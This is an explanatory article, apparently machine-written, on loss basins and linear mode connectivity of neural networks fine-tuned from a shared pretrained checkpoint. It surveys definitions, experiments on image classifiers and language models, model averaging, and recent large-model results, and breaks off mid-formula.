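# Basins of models fine-tuned from a shared pretrained checkpoint

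## What does it mean for fine-tuned models to share a basin?

In deep learning, a basin is a region of low loss in the space of a neural network's weights, where one can mix trained models weight by weight without making them worse. Networks that start from the same pretrained weights and train separately on a new task often end up in the same basin. Someone with several trained networks would normally have to keep them all and combine their answers. *Model Merging* (2026) notes that where averaging works, one can instead interpolate the weights and run a single network.

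Shared basins also matter scientifically. If pretraining determines the region where later training ends, it may also determine something about how the resulting models behave, and two models that end in separate regions may solve the task in different ways. Testing these claims requires a fairly exact definition of a basin. Researchers developed most of the definitions between 2018 and 2022, working with image classifiers and small text models, and they did not all settle on the same one.

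### Training, fine-tuning and testing

A neural network turns an input into an output using weights, adjustable numbers that often run to the millions even in small networks. The loss measures how wrong the outputs are on a given set of examples, so lower is better. One can picture each setting of the weights as a point on a map and its loss as the height of the ground there, so that training moves downhill. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent, repeatedly takes a small random batch of examples, computes which change in the weights would lower the loss on that batch, and makes a small change of that kind.

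Pretraining is the first and usually the longest such walk, on a broad task such as guessing missing words in a large body of text or labelling a large collection of photographs. The weights saved at the end are the pretrained checkpoint. Fine-tuning continues from this checkpoint with data from the target task, which is the task the model is meant to perform. A text classifier also needs a new output layer with one output per label, and this layer's weights start out random.

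Two fine-tuning runs that train the same checkpoint on the same task, with the same data and settings, still produce different models. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), Juneja, Bansal and colleagues compared large sets of classifiers fine-tuned from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Within each set, the runs differed only in the random seed, the number that starts the random number generator. In most of these runs, the seed determined only the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples.

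After training, researchers test a model on examples it was not trained on. In-distribution test data resemble the training data, usually because they come from the same source, while out-of-distribution data differ from them in some systematic way. In natural language inference, for example, a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. MNLI is a common training set for this task, and a model can do well on much of it by answering yes whenever the two sentences share their words. A shortcut like this, which works on most of the training data, is called a heuristic. It gives the wrong answer for "The dog scared the cat" followed by "The dog was scared by the cat". In 2019, McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a diagnostic set, meaning a test set designed to expose such shortcuts, from sentence pairs on which they fail. Two models can score almost the same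 on MNLI's own test data and very differently on HANS. The rule that a model in effect follows on out-of-distribution data, whether or not it is a shortcut, is its generalization strategy.

### The loss barrier

Write A and B for the weights of two models with the same architecture, and mix them in proportions α and 1 − α:

αA + (1 − α)B

The mixture is B at α = 0, A at α = 1, and the plain average of the two at α = 0.5. The mixtures form a straight line between the two models, and evaluating models along this line is called linear interpolation. Researchers do this without training the models in between. They set the network's weights to each mixture, run the network on a dataset and record the loss. Because a network has many layers with a nonlinear step at each, there is no general reason to expect a mixture of two good sets of weights to be good.

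The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss L on this line exceeds the matching mix of the two models' own losses:

Barrier(A, B) = max over α from 0 to 1 of { L(αA + (1 − α)B) − (αL(A) + (1 − α)L(B)) }

The loss barrier between two models is the maximum difference between the loss at a point on the straight line connecting their weights and the linear interpolation of their two losses at that point. This difference is zero at both ends of the line, so the barrier is never negative. When the barrier is negligible, the two models are linearly connected.

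Juneja and colleagues took this formula from Entezari and colleagues (2021). A slightly older version, still widely used, comes from *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019), which subtracts the mean of the two endpoints' errors. The two formulas agree when the endpoints are equally good. But if one model has a loss of 0.2, the other has a loss of 0.6, and the loss climbs evenly between them, the ramp formula gives a barrier of 0 while the mean formula gives 0.2, even though the line has no bump. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) warns about this case.

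Connectedness is a matter of degree, and whether a pair of models counts as connected depends on how large a rise in error or loss one treats as negligible. Frankle and colleagues evaluated 30 evenly spaced values of α and counted a pair as connected if the error rose by less than 2 percentage points. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (Sharma, Kwok and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual threshold as the noise expected from estimating the loss on a finite sample.

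### The convexity gap

A barrier of zero between two models can hide a bump further in. Take a line on which someone has measured the loss at five points:

| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the mixed model | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Matching mix of the endpoint losses | 0.50 | 0.505 | 0.51 | 0.515 | 0.52 |
| Difference | 0 | −0.105 | −0.03 | −0.095 | 0 |

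The difference is nowhere positive, so the barrier between the endpoints is zero and the two models count as linearly connected. Yet the line plainly runs through two hollows with a ridge between them. To pick up the ridge, Juneja and colleagues defined the convexity gap, the largest loss barrier on any sub-segment of the line:

Gap(A, B) = max over all points P and Q on the line from A to B of Barrier(P, Q)

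The convexity gap on this grid is 0.07, and it occurs on the sub-segment from α = 0.25 to α = 0.75. The losses at its ends are 0.40 and 0.42, so linear interpolation gives 0.41 at the midpoint. The measured loss there is 0.48, which is 0.07 higher. The next-largest excess on the grid is 0.04, on the sub-segment from α = 0.25 to α = 1. A finer grid could raise the gap but not lower it.

Juneja and colleagues use the stricter measure because they wanted to know whether two models could reach the same low-loss points in training by moving only downhill. In the table, the model at α = 0 can move along the line to a loss of 0.40 without any increase, but it would then have to go back up to 0.48 to reach the other minimum.

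Curves of this shape occur in practice. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, trained pairs of classifiers on different parts of a dataset and found that some mixtures had a lower loss than either endpoint while a bump remained between them, with a matching drop in accuracy. They measured the bump from the average of the low points on the line, which also gives 0.07 in the worked example. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, found a similar pattern in accuracy using image classifiers that were trained independently rather than fine-tuned from a common checkpoint. They matched the networks neuron by neuron and interpolated between them. In the widest networks for which they tabulate results, accuracy a tenth of the way along was on average 0.18 percentage points higher than at the nearer endpoint,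 then fell toward the middle. The gain was tiny but recurred consistently across their experiments.

In practice the gap is a fairly coarse measurement. Juneja and colleagues computed it from losses at steps of 0.1 in α, on a random sample of 512 examples.

### Definitions of a basin

In the plainest usage, a basin is a region whose models are linearly connected to one another. Many papers use the term more loosely. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) complain in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* that authors often just mean an area where the loss is fairly low, and Hepburn and colleagues use "basin" and "local minimum" interchangeably. Two of these papers define the term formally, but their definitions cover somewhat different things.

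Juneja and colleagues define an ε-convex basin, where ε is a tolerance of zero or more. It is a convex set of weight settings, meaning that the set contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. For any points w₁, …, wₖ in the set, and any proportions a₁, …, aₖ that are not negative and add up to 1, it must satisfy

L(a₁w₁ + … + aₖwₖ) ≤ ε + a₁L(w₁) + … + aₖL(wₖ)

Under this inequality, the loss at a weighted average of points can exceed the same weighted average of their losses by at most ε. When ε = 0, this is ordinary convexity. A group of trained models forms an ε-convex basin if the inequality holds throughout the region they span. Any two models in the basin then have a convexity gap of at most ε, because every sub-segment between them lies in that region and the two-point inequality limits the loss barrier on each one to ε. The two models in the table therefore cannot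 share an ε-convex basin for any ε below 0.07.

Neyshabur and colleagues, who studied fine-tuned image classifiers, describe something more like a flat valley floor with walls. Their (ε, δ)-basin is also a convex set, and it must meet three conditions. First, the loss at a random point in the set must differ from the set's mean loss by no more than ε on average. The other two conditions concern the boundary point reached by following the line from one random point in the set through another. If random noise of size δ is added to the weights at that boundary point, the loss must on average be at least 2ε above the mean. The same must hold after moving farther outward along the line by a random distance of the order of δ.

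The two definitions treat a smooth bowl differently. Under the definition of Juneja and colleagues, the whole bowl, including its steep sides, is an ε-convex basin with ε = 0. Under the definition of Neyshabur and colleagues, only a part near the bottom can qualify for a small ε, because the loss varies too much higher up. Their definition also allows a few high-loss points in the interior, which the inequality of Juneja and colleagues does not.

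The inequality covers any number of points at once, so checking every pair is not enough when averaging more than two models. Suppose that mixing three models in proportions a, b and c gives a loss of 0.40 + 5.4abc. On the line between any two of them, the third proportion is zero, so the loss stays at 0.40 and every pairwise barrier and convexity gap is zero. But the equal average of all three has a loss of 0.60. Juneja and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they plotted the loss over planes through three fine-tuned models. The loss was higher in the middle even when all three came from the same well-connected group, though the raised area was smaller than for mixed groups.

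Sharma and colleagues raise a related objection about networks trained from scratch. Earlier experiments connected such networks in pairs, with a separate adjustment for each pair, which does not establish that three or more can be merged together. Joint averages can still work. In *Mode Combinability* (2023), the best mixture of three image classifiers lay in the interior of the triangle between them. But the classifiers were extremely wide networks, and the paper presents the result as a highlighted example, so it is little evidence of how often joint averages work.

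### Why the path must be straight

If curved paths counted, nearly all trained networks would belong to a single basin, and the term would not distinguish between them. *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues, 2018) trained two networks from different random starting weights, held both fixed, and joined them by a path with a single bend. It then trained the bend by repeatedly picking a random point on the path and moving the bend to lower the loss at that point. Training loss and test error hardly changed along the resulting path. Midway along the straight line between two VGG-16 networks trained on a ten-class dataset, however, test error was 90%, the same as random guessing. Draxler and colleagues independently found such curves in the same year.

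Neyshabur and colleagues restricted themselves to straight lines to avoid a trivial result. Juneja and colleagues confirmed that this concern applies to fine-tuned models. They easily found curved paths of nearly constant in-distribution loss between text classifiers that a straight line did not connect.

Low-loss straight lines are rarer. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) names two settings in which they commonly appear, one where the networks share the early part of their training and one where the neurons of one network have been reordered to match the other's. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with the weights that lead into and out of them, leaves a network's function unchanged, so two networks trained from scratch can compute the same function and still have high loss on the line between them. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) put the number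 of such orderings for the image classifier ResNet-50 at about 10 to the power 55,109. Fine-tuning runs from a shared checkpoint all start with the same ordering, which largely removes this problem. When Juneja and colleagues applied the matching method of Ainsworth and colleagues to their text classifiers, the match it found moved no neurons.

### Connected on which loss, and on which data?

The barrier between two models depends on the loss and the dataset used to measure it. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) includes the dataset in its definition, but papers often call two models connected without naming the dataset, even though the choice can change whether they count as connected. Frankle and colleagues trained pairs of copies of the image classifier Inception-v3 from a common, partly trained state. The copies became connected in test error once the shared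 training was long enough, but they did not become connected in training error anywhere in the range the experiment covered.

Whether the barrier is measured in loss or accuracy also matters. Hepburn and colleagues found cases where accuracy fell by up to 15% even though the loss barrier was between 0.1 and 1, which they call small.

For fine-tuned models, the loss along a path differs most sharply between in-distribution and diagnostic data. Juneja and colleagues interpolated linearly between BERT classifiers that did well on the HANS diagnostic set and others that did badly. The loss on MNLI's validation data, which is in-distribution, rose to a peak between the models, but the loss on HANS did not. Along curved paths between these models, the MNLI loss stayed nearly constant and the HANS loss peaked.

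## Do models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint end up linearly connected?

Models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint usually end up linearly connected, as long as one measures loss or accuracy on test data from the task they learned. The first clear evidence came from image classifiers in 2020. Over the next three years, other groups ran similar tests on language models, on models fine-tuned for different tasks, and on averages of many models. Their results were also mostly positive, but some of them disagreed because the groups measured different quantities along the line between models.

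### Image classifiers

Neyshabur and colleagues trained copies of ResNet-50 on the same target data from two kinds of starting point. Some copies started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and others started from random weights. The networks trained from random weights are the control, because they would also be connected if a shared task and architecture were enough to connect two networks.

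Some of the target data looked very different from photographs. CheXpert consists of chest X-rays, in which the network has to detect five conditions, such as an enlarged heart. The other three datasets come from DomainNet, which shows the same 345 kinds of object in different styles. "Real" contains photographs, "clipart" contains clip art, and "quickdraw" contains doodles by players of an online drawing game. Each network trained on 50,000 images. The networks had no batch normalization, a standard component that rescales a network's internal signals using statistics gathered in training. Those statistics may not suit a mixture of two networks, so leaving the component out removes one possible cause of a spurious barrier.

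On the DomainNet sets they measured test accuracy along the line and, in an appendix, cross-entropy, the usual classifier loss, which is high when a network gives the right label a low probability. On CheXpert they measured cross-entropy and AUC, the probability that a network scores a random X-ray with the condition higher than a random one without it. Two networks trained from scratch showed a clear barrier every time, while two fine-tuned networks showed essentially no barrier on any of the datasets, and some networks along the line between them slightly outperformed both endpoints.

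Mismatched neuron orderings could explain that barrier, but pairs trained from scratch on the DomainNet sets still had large barriers, only slightly smaller, when both networks began with identical random weights. These networks shared a starting point, and therefore an initial neuron ordering, but only pairs that started from pretrained weights ended up linearly connected.

Networks that train on CheXpert for long enough overfit, improving on the training images while getting worse on the test images. But interpolating between the best checkpoints of the runs showed the same pattern as interpolating between the final ones. There was even a small barrier between the best and final checkpoints of a single run from scratch, but none within a fine-tuning run. The choice of measure also matters, because the fine-tuned networks ended with a better AUC than the networks trained from scratch but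 a higher test loss, presumably because they were overconfident in some of their wrong answers.

These comparisons used two random runs of each kind per dataset. This is enough to show that pretraining can determine whether there is a barrier, but it would probably miss a split that affects a minority of runs. Juneja and colleagues, who found a split among some of their BERT classifiers, used much larger sets of runs.

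To estimate how far the basin extends, Neyshabur and colleagues continued each line past the two fine-tuned networks, letting α run from −1 to 2. The networks turned out to sit close to the edge. From these lines the authors calculated the ε and δ of their own basin definition, with test error as the loss:

| Target data | Mean test error in the basin | ε | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.2111 | 0.0038 | 49.14 |
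| Clipart | 0.2152 | 0.0054 | 98.28 |
| Quickdraw | 0.3294 | 0.0034 | 49.14 |

For the real set, this means that error inside the basin differed from 21.1% by less than 0.4 percentage points on average, and that noise or outward steps of size about 49 raised it by at least twice that much. Pairs trained from scratch did not share a basin for any reasonable ε. The sizes are rough, because the δ for clipart is exactly double the other two, apparently due to a coarse grid, and because each estimate comes from a single line, although the definition concerns a convex set of any dimension.

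### How alike are the fine-tuned networks?

Two networks can be linearly connected and still give different answers, so the authors also compared their mistakes, their internal features and their weights.

The evidence from comparing the networks' mistakes is mixed. On clipart, exactly one of the two fine-tuned networks was wrong on 1,203 images, against 1,631 for the two networks trained from scratch. But the fine-tuned networks were also more accurate (about 74% against 58%), and both were wrong on 3,165 images, against 5,359 for the pair trained from scratch. Of the images that at least one network in a pair got wrong, the fine-tuned pair disagreed on 28% and the other pair on 23%, so the fine-tuned networks' mistakes overlapped slightly less. CheXpert allows a fairer comparison because the two kinds of network were about equally accurate. There, the fine-tuned pair disagreed less on all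 five conditions, both in raw numbers and as a share.

For the features, they used centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019. One runs both networks on the same images and records the activations of a given layer. For each network separately, one then computes how similar the layer's response to each image is to its response to every other image, which gives a square table of similarities. One centers both tables, so that every row and column averages zero, and compares them entry by entry. If K and L are the centered tables,

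CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

A score of 1 means that the two layers treat the same images as alike and the same images as different, and a score near 0 means that the two patterns are unrelated. The order of the neurons has no effect on the score. ResNet-50 has a first convolution followed by four groups of layers, and the scores for pairs of networks were as follows:

| Part of the network | CheXpert, fine-tuned | CheXpert, from scratch | Clipart, fine-tuned | Clipart, from scratch |
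|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 0.67 | 0.002 | 0.43 | 0.003 |
| Layer 1 | 0.82 | 0.009 | 0.19 | 0.003 |
| Layer 2 | 0.61 | 0.0004 | 0.43 | 0.009 |
| Layer 3 | 0.41 | 0.0004 | 0.26 | 0.003 |
| Layer 4 | 0.16 | 0.042 | 0.12 | 0.001 |

The contrast is large for every group of layers on both datasets. Neyshabur and colleagues describe the fine-tuned networks as highly similar across layers, but this fits the early layers on CheXpert much better than the last group on CheXpert or any of the layers on clipart. The scores near zero are also odd, because Kornblith and colleagues had promoted CKA for its ability to match layers between networks trained from different random weights. One would therefore expect it to find more in common between two networks that had learned the same task.

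The weights give a simpler picture. The distance between two networks is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their weights:

| Target data | Between two fine-tuned networks | Between two networks trained from scratch | From a fine-tuned network to the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 200 | 255 | 237 |
| Clipart | 178 | 822 | 157 |
| Quickdraw | 219 | 777 | 195 |
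| Real | 193 | 815 | 165 |

On the DomainNet sets, networks trained from scratch ended about four times as far apart as fine-tuned ones. On CheXpert, they ended only about a quarter farther apart, but there was still a clear barrier between the networks trained from scratch, so distance alone does not determine whether two networks are connected.

If both fine-tuning runs on clipart moved 157 from the checkpoint and ended 178 apart, their directions of movement differed by about 69 degrees. The same calculation gives about 70 degrees for the other two DomainNet sets and 50 for CheXpert. Two random directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost exactly at right angles, so the runs shared a good deal of their movement.

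In an appendix, Neyshabur and colleagues interpolated between networks fine-tuned on different DomainNet styles and measured test accuracy and cross-entropy. All the styles share the same 345 labels, so a network fine-tuned on one can be tested directly on another. In one case they mixed a quickdraw network with a real-photograph network and tested the mixtures on clipart, which neither had trained on. They found no barrier in any of these tests, and accuracy was higher in the middle of the line. They suggest that the fine-tuned networks for all the domains lie in one basin. That is plausible for these three styles, but they only mixed two networks at a time, and the task was the same throughout.

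### Language models fine-tuned on one task

*Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models* (Qin, Qian and colleagues, 2022) was the main early test on text. Most of its experiments used T5-base, a Google model that takes text as input and produces text as output. The researchers fine-tuned pairs of copies that differed in a single respect, evaluated 24 evenly spaced mixtures of each pair, and averaged the results over three repetitions. They mainly measured performance on the test set, but they also plotted the loss and found that when performance dropped, loss generally rose.

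On MNLI and on ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension dataset, copies that saw the training examples in a different order were well connected, whether they trained for 10,000, 30,000 or 50,000 steps. Copies trained on MNLI and a sentiment dataset also stayed well connected despite moderate differences in learning rate and batch size. Different starting weights made no difference either, but that test was mild because the only change was random noise with a standard deviation of 0.0002 added to the pretrained weights. The paper sets no threshold for what counts as a drop, arguing that the results were clear enough without one.

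In a more informative test, they split MNLI into two halves and fine-tuned one copy on each. The two copies shared no training examples and were still connected, so the connection cannot depend on both models having memorized the same examples.

Qin and colleagues also ran most of these tests with adapters, which are small modules inserted into a pretrained model and trained while the original weights stay frozen. This meant training only about 2.4% as many weights. Performance dipped slightly at the midpoint between two sets of adapters trained from the same starting weights with different data orders, though the authors call the dip negligible. It dropped sharply between adapters with different random starting weights. The authors suspect that connectivity improves with the number of trainable weights. But unlike in ordinary fine-tuning, none of the adapters' weights come from pretraining,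 so two adapters with different random starts have no common starting point in the space being interpolated. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

To find out how much pretraining is needed for fine-tuned models to be linearly connected, researchers pretrained a RoBERTa-base model, a close relative of BERT, from scratch and saved checkpoints along the way. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on MNLI from different initializations and measured test performance along the straight line between the copies' weights. The drop in performance along this line shrank with longer pretraining and disappeared beyond 6,250 steps, which they estimate took about 5% as much computation as the original pretraining of BERT.

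### Different datasets and different tasks

Interpolations between models for different tasks are hard to evaluate, since a model fine-tuned on one task may be useless at another. Qin and colleagues first tried pairs of datasets for the same task. They interpolated from a T5 model fine-tuned on MNLI to one fine-tuned on ANLI, a harder inference dataset built from examples that earlier models had gotten wrong. Accuracy on MNLI fell almost steadily along the line while accuracy on ANLI rose, and no interpolated model was much worse than both endpoints. The same held for two sentiment datasets, one of film reviews and one of Yelp business reviews. Along the line from MNLI to ANLI, the interpolated models first got wrong the MNLI training examples that had been hard to learn, and only later the easy ones.

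They then interpolated between a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on MNLI and one fine-tuned on SST-2, a sentiment dataset. They concluded that models for different tasks are disconnected, because each model did no better than chance at the other's task. Their notion of connection differs from one based on the loss barrier, since a bad endpoint does not by itself create a barrier. They also found that the good regions for the two tasks moved closer together with longer pretraining. At 60,000 steps, no mixture on the line was poor at both tasks.

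Gueta, Venezian and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge is a Region in Weight Space for Finetuned Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 36 English classification datasets. An output layer trained to judge inference can't be expected to separate positive film reviews from negative ones, whatever the rest of the network has learned. To avoid the resulting chance-level scores, they replaced the output layer of every model and every mixture with a new linear one, trained only that layer on the target dataset, and measured the test loss.

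By this measure, models for different tasks were connected on average. Five MNLI models were each mixed with five SST-2 models, giving 25 pairs, and the mixtures had lower average loss over a dozen varied datasets than the fine-tuned models at either end. Mixtures of two MNLI models also did as well as or better than the endpoints on MNLI itself, as did mixtures of MNLI models with models for ESNLI, a second inference dataset, on a set of inference datasets.

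The result across tasks is weaker than it sounds, for two reasons. First, a new output layer can make up for changes in the network that would have made the old one fail. The loss therefore reflects whether a mixture still has useful features, and the mixture might perform badly without the new layer. Second, averaging over a dozen datasets favours the middle of the line, because each endpoint is a specialist. The average could also hide a barrier on one dataset. The two groups' findings are therefore compatible. Fine-tuning on one task leaves a model unable to perform another, but mixing models for different tasks does not destroy what they have learned.

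In the same experiments, models fine-tuned on the same dataset tended to move in similar directions from the pretrained weights. Gueta and colleagues subtracted the pretrained weights from those of each fine-tuned model and grouped the models by the angles between the resulting directions. With 20 runs for each of 12 datasets, the groups matched the datasets with 98% accuracy. With datasets for inference, sentiment and topic classification, the groups matched the task with 90% accuracy. To rule out the amount of training data as the cause, they fine-tuned models on samples of 200 to 3,000 examples, and the models still grouped by dataset and not by sample size. Grouping by the distance between weights did not produce clear groups. The result for angles agrees with those one can calculate for the image classifiers, where runs on the same data moved in partly the same direction. *Extracting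 information from fine-tuned weights*, a 2025 paper, also reports that fine-tuned weights carry information about the data used for fine-tuning.

These directions depend on the checkpoint. Models fine-tuned on the same datasets from two separately pretrained versions of RoBERTa-base grouped by the checkpoint they came from, regardless of the dataset. Both versions performed comparably, so each checkpoint evidently has its own set of regions nearby, rather than sharing a single region for each ability.

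### Regions instead of lines

Gueta and colleagues also tested random weighted averages of a whole group of models, not just pairs, again measuring test loss with a new output layer. For MNLI, they had five fine-tuned models and drew five averages of them. The averages had lower loss than all the models fine-tuned on other datasets, and lower loss than the MNLI models in 22 of 25 comparisons (88%).

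They repeated this comparison for wider groups of models. Averages of models fine-tuned on different inference datasets beat the individual models in 96.7% of comparisons, with the loss averaged over those datasets. For models fine-tuned on a dozen varied datasets, the figure was 90%. Averaging the loss over datasets favors mixtures of specialists, so the MNLI result is the cleanest of the three, although also the smallest.

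Moving past the fine-tuned models raised the loss quickly, as it had for image classifiers. In both cases the fine-tuned models seem to lie near the edge of a region whose middle is at least as good. Accuracy also stayed just as high after moves in random directions from the average of the MNLI models, as long as the moves went no farther from it than the fine-tuned models were. The directions in which the fine-tuned models differed from one another were therefore not special. Moving from the average toward the point where all weights are zero did no harm even at greater distances, which remains unexplained.

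If the middle of the region is better, averaging should improve a model with little extra compute. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested this on large image models in *Model soups*. Practitioners commonly fine-tune a checkpoint many times with different settings, keep the run with the best validation accuracy, and discard the rest. The paper instead averages the weights of several runs and calls the result a soup. Its "greedy" recipe ranks the runs by validation accuracy, starts with the best, and tries adding the others one at a time, keeping each in the average only if validation accuracy does not fall.

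"Model soups" first plots the plane through CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions, and two models fine-tuned from it on ImageNet. The plots show training loss and test error on ImageNet, and test error on five out-of-distribution versions of it, including one made of sketches. The test-error surfaces were bowl-shaped in and out of distribution, and neither fine-tuned model was at the bottom. Averaging two models generally helped more when the angle between their directions from the checkpoint was wider, so some variety in fine-tuning settings was useful.

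The main CLIP experiment in "Model soups" used 72 models fine-tuned with random hyperparameters. The greedy recipe kept five of them, and averaging their weights produced a model 0.7 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet than the best single model. For ViT-G, a much larger Google image model, the averaged model reached 90.94% on ImageNet, a record at the time, compared with 90.78% for the best single model. Mean accuracy on the five out-of-distribution test sets rose from 84.68% to 85.02%.

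These gains are real but small, and only indirect evidence about basins. The recipe rejected 67 of the 72 CLIP models. Some may have been in another basin, which Wortsman and colleagues consider possible for runs with high learning rates, but a run that is worse than the others can also lower the averaged model's accuracy. The recipe does not distinguish between the two cases. It also cannot do worse on the validation data than the best single model, so a successful soup shows that some of the runs combine well, but not how many.

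On text, Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and T5 classifiers and found smaller gains than on images. Qin and colleagues measured the gain for pairs of T5 models that differed only in data order. They used development data to pick the best mixture on the line between the two models, then compared its test accuracy on MNLI with that of the better endpoint. The mixture scored 85.97% and the endpoint 85.85% after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, 87.36% and 87.29% after 30,000, and 87.88% and 87.52% after 50,000.

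## Does the finding hold for today's large language models?

Most of the language models in these early experiments had a few hundred million weights or fewer. Current models have billions, and their training after pretraining often includes reinforcement learning as well as fine-tuning on examples. Accuracy measurements from 2025 and 2026 mostly agree with the older result, in that a mixture of two models trained from the same checkpoint usually still works. Loss measurements support it less. One group found a loss barrier that grew with the length of training, and another found a sharp barrier between models trained by two different methods.

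### Evolution strategies and reinforcement learning

Hoy, Wang and Pan (*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, 2026) trained two copies of Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, on four tasks in a row, with 200 training prompts per task. The tasks were Countdown (combining given numbers to reach a target), mathematics problems, chemistry questions, and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage). They trained one copy with evolution strategies (ES) and the other with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that DeepSeek used for its R1 reasoning model.

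ES uses no gradients. At each step it makes 30 copies of the model, adds different random noise to the weights of each, and scores the copies on the training prompts. It then shifts the weights toward the noise in the copies that scored above average and away from the noise in the others:

new weights = old weights + η × (1/N) × Σ Zᵢεᵢ

Here εᵢ is the noise in copy i, Zᵢ is that copy's score in standard deviations from the mean, N is the number of copies and η sets the step size. In GRPO, the model writes eight answers to each prompt, and a gradient step raises the probability of the answers that score above the group's average.

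Training on Countdown alone raised the model's accuracy from 20.5% to 75.1% with 100 steps of ES and to 74.5% with GRPO, but the two methods changed the weights in very different ways. The table shows the length of each update, which is the trained model's distance from the original, and the cosine between the two updates, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

| After training on | ES update | Pure random walk | GRPO update | Cosine |
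|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 87.28 | 86.8 | 1.00 | 0.00010 |
| Mathematics | 122.76 | 122.8 | 1.15 | 0.00016 |
| Chemistry | 149.99 | 150.4 | 1.65 | 0.00022 |
| BoolQ | 173.00 | 173.7 | 1.84 | 0.00027 |

The "pure random walk" column follows from a formula in the same paper. Even if the scores carried no information, ES would still move the model, because 30 random noises don't cancel exactly. After T steps, the expected squared length of the update would be η²Td/N, where d is the number of weights. With η = 0.00075, N = 30 and 100 steps per task, the formula matches the measured lengths to within 1%. So the roughly hundredfold difference in length is almost entirely accumulated noise and is a poor measure of how much the model learned.

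Hoy and colleagues then interpolated between the ES model and the GRPO model after each task. Accuracy changed smoothly along the line, and the mixtures often matched or beat both endpoints. They describe this as the absence of a loss barrier, but they scored every answer as right or wrong. Their measure is closer to the accuracy barrier that Kiss and colleagues define separately, which compares the lowest accuracy on the line with the average accuracy of the endpoints. They also tested only five values of α, including the two endpoints, so they could have missed a narrow dip between points.

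The difference in length is another problem. After four tasks, the GRPO model lies only 1.84 from the original model, while the ES model lies 173 away. Every point on the line between them is therefore within 1.84 of the line from the ES model back to the original. Geometrically, the experiment mostly tests the effect of scaling the ES update down to three quarters, a half and a quarter of its length.

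It is still a real test, because the short GRPO update has a large effect on behavior. An update of length 1.00 was enough to teach the model Countdown, and noise dozens of times longer evidently did not erase that ability, though it plausibly could have.

The paper's explanation is that ES makes a small useful change plus a long random walk in directions that don't affect the tasks, while GRPO makes only the useful change. This probably explains most of the result, but the measured cosines don't fit the simplest version of it. If both methods had made the same useful change, the cosine after four tasks would be about 1.84/173, or 0.011, but the measured value is about forty times smaller. Either the useful changes were largely different, or much of the GRPO update also had no effect on the tasks. Hoy and colleagues compare their cosines with a rougher quantity, √(r/d), where r is the number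 of directions that matter for the task. The two match if r is about 100, but they had no independent estimate of r.

The smooth line is a result about the four trained tasks, and moving in the directions of the random walk can hurt performance on others. Over the course of training on the four tasks, the ES model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the GRPO model's rose to 78.3%.

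### A flat region around a single model

Large models tolerate considerable random noise in their weights. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) moved the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-weight Mistral model by increasing amounts in a random direction. They tested general knowledge, mathematics, programming and the refusal of harmful requests. Scores stayed the same up to a certain distance and then collapsed.

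They call the flat region a basin. The basin was wider in larger models, and in a Qwen model with half a billion weights there was no clear edge, only a gradual decline. In both Llama and Qwen, the basin was narrower for programming than for general knowledge. In a small model the group pretrained themselves, it widened as pretraining went on.

A statistical test on Qwen2.5-7B checked whether a few random directions were representative. With 99% confidence, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight left the refusal score unchanged in more than 90% of directions. The longest ES update in the table above is about 0.0027 per weight. The comparison is rough because the models and benchmarks differ, but it suggests that much of the connectivity between the ES and GRPO models is just this tolerance of noise.

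This sense of "basin" differs from the one used for pairs of models. It concerns the neighborhood of one model in most directions, whereas linear connectivity concerns the direction from one trained model to another, and training does not move a model in a random direction. Chen and colleagues also found directions in which a very small step destroyed every ability they tested. Fine-tuning directions fell between these extremes. In the direction from Qwen2.5-7B to an official fine-tuned version of it, the safety score had about the same flat region as in random directions. In the direction of a version fine-tuned on Alpaca, an instruction dataset less like the original training data, the flat region was narrower and its edge sharper. Fine-tuning on harmful data can quickly remove a model's safety behavior.

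The flat region also depends on scoring answers as right or wrong. When Chen and colleagues used benchmarks based on likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to given text, the surface was smooth and had no such edge. Suppose noise lowers the probability a model gives the correct answer from 0.9 to 0.6. That answer is still the most probable, so the score doesn't change, but the cross-entropy loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51. Two models can therefore have a substantial loss barrier between them but no accuracy barrier.

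Chen and colleagues argue that this threshold effect does not fully explain the flat region. Inside it, a model's wording often changed considerably while its final answer stayed correct. This is evidence that the ability is robust, but not that the loss is flat.

They also use the flat region to derive a guarantee for fine-tuning. Take a model that scores p on average when noise of standard deviation σ is added to its weights. If fine-tuning moves it a distance D, its average score under the same noise is at least

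Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

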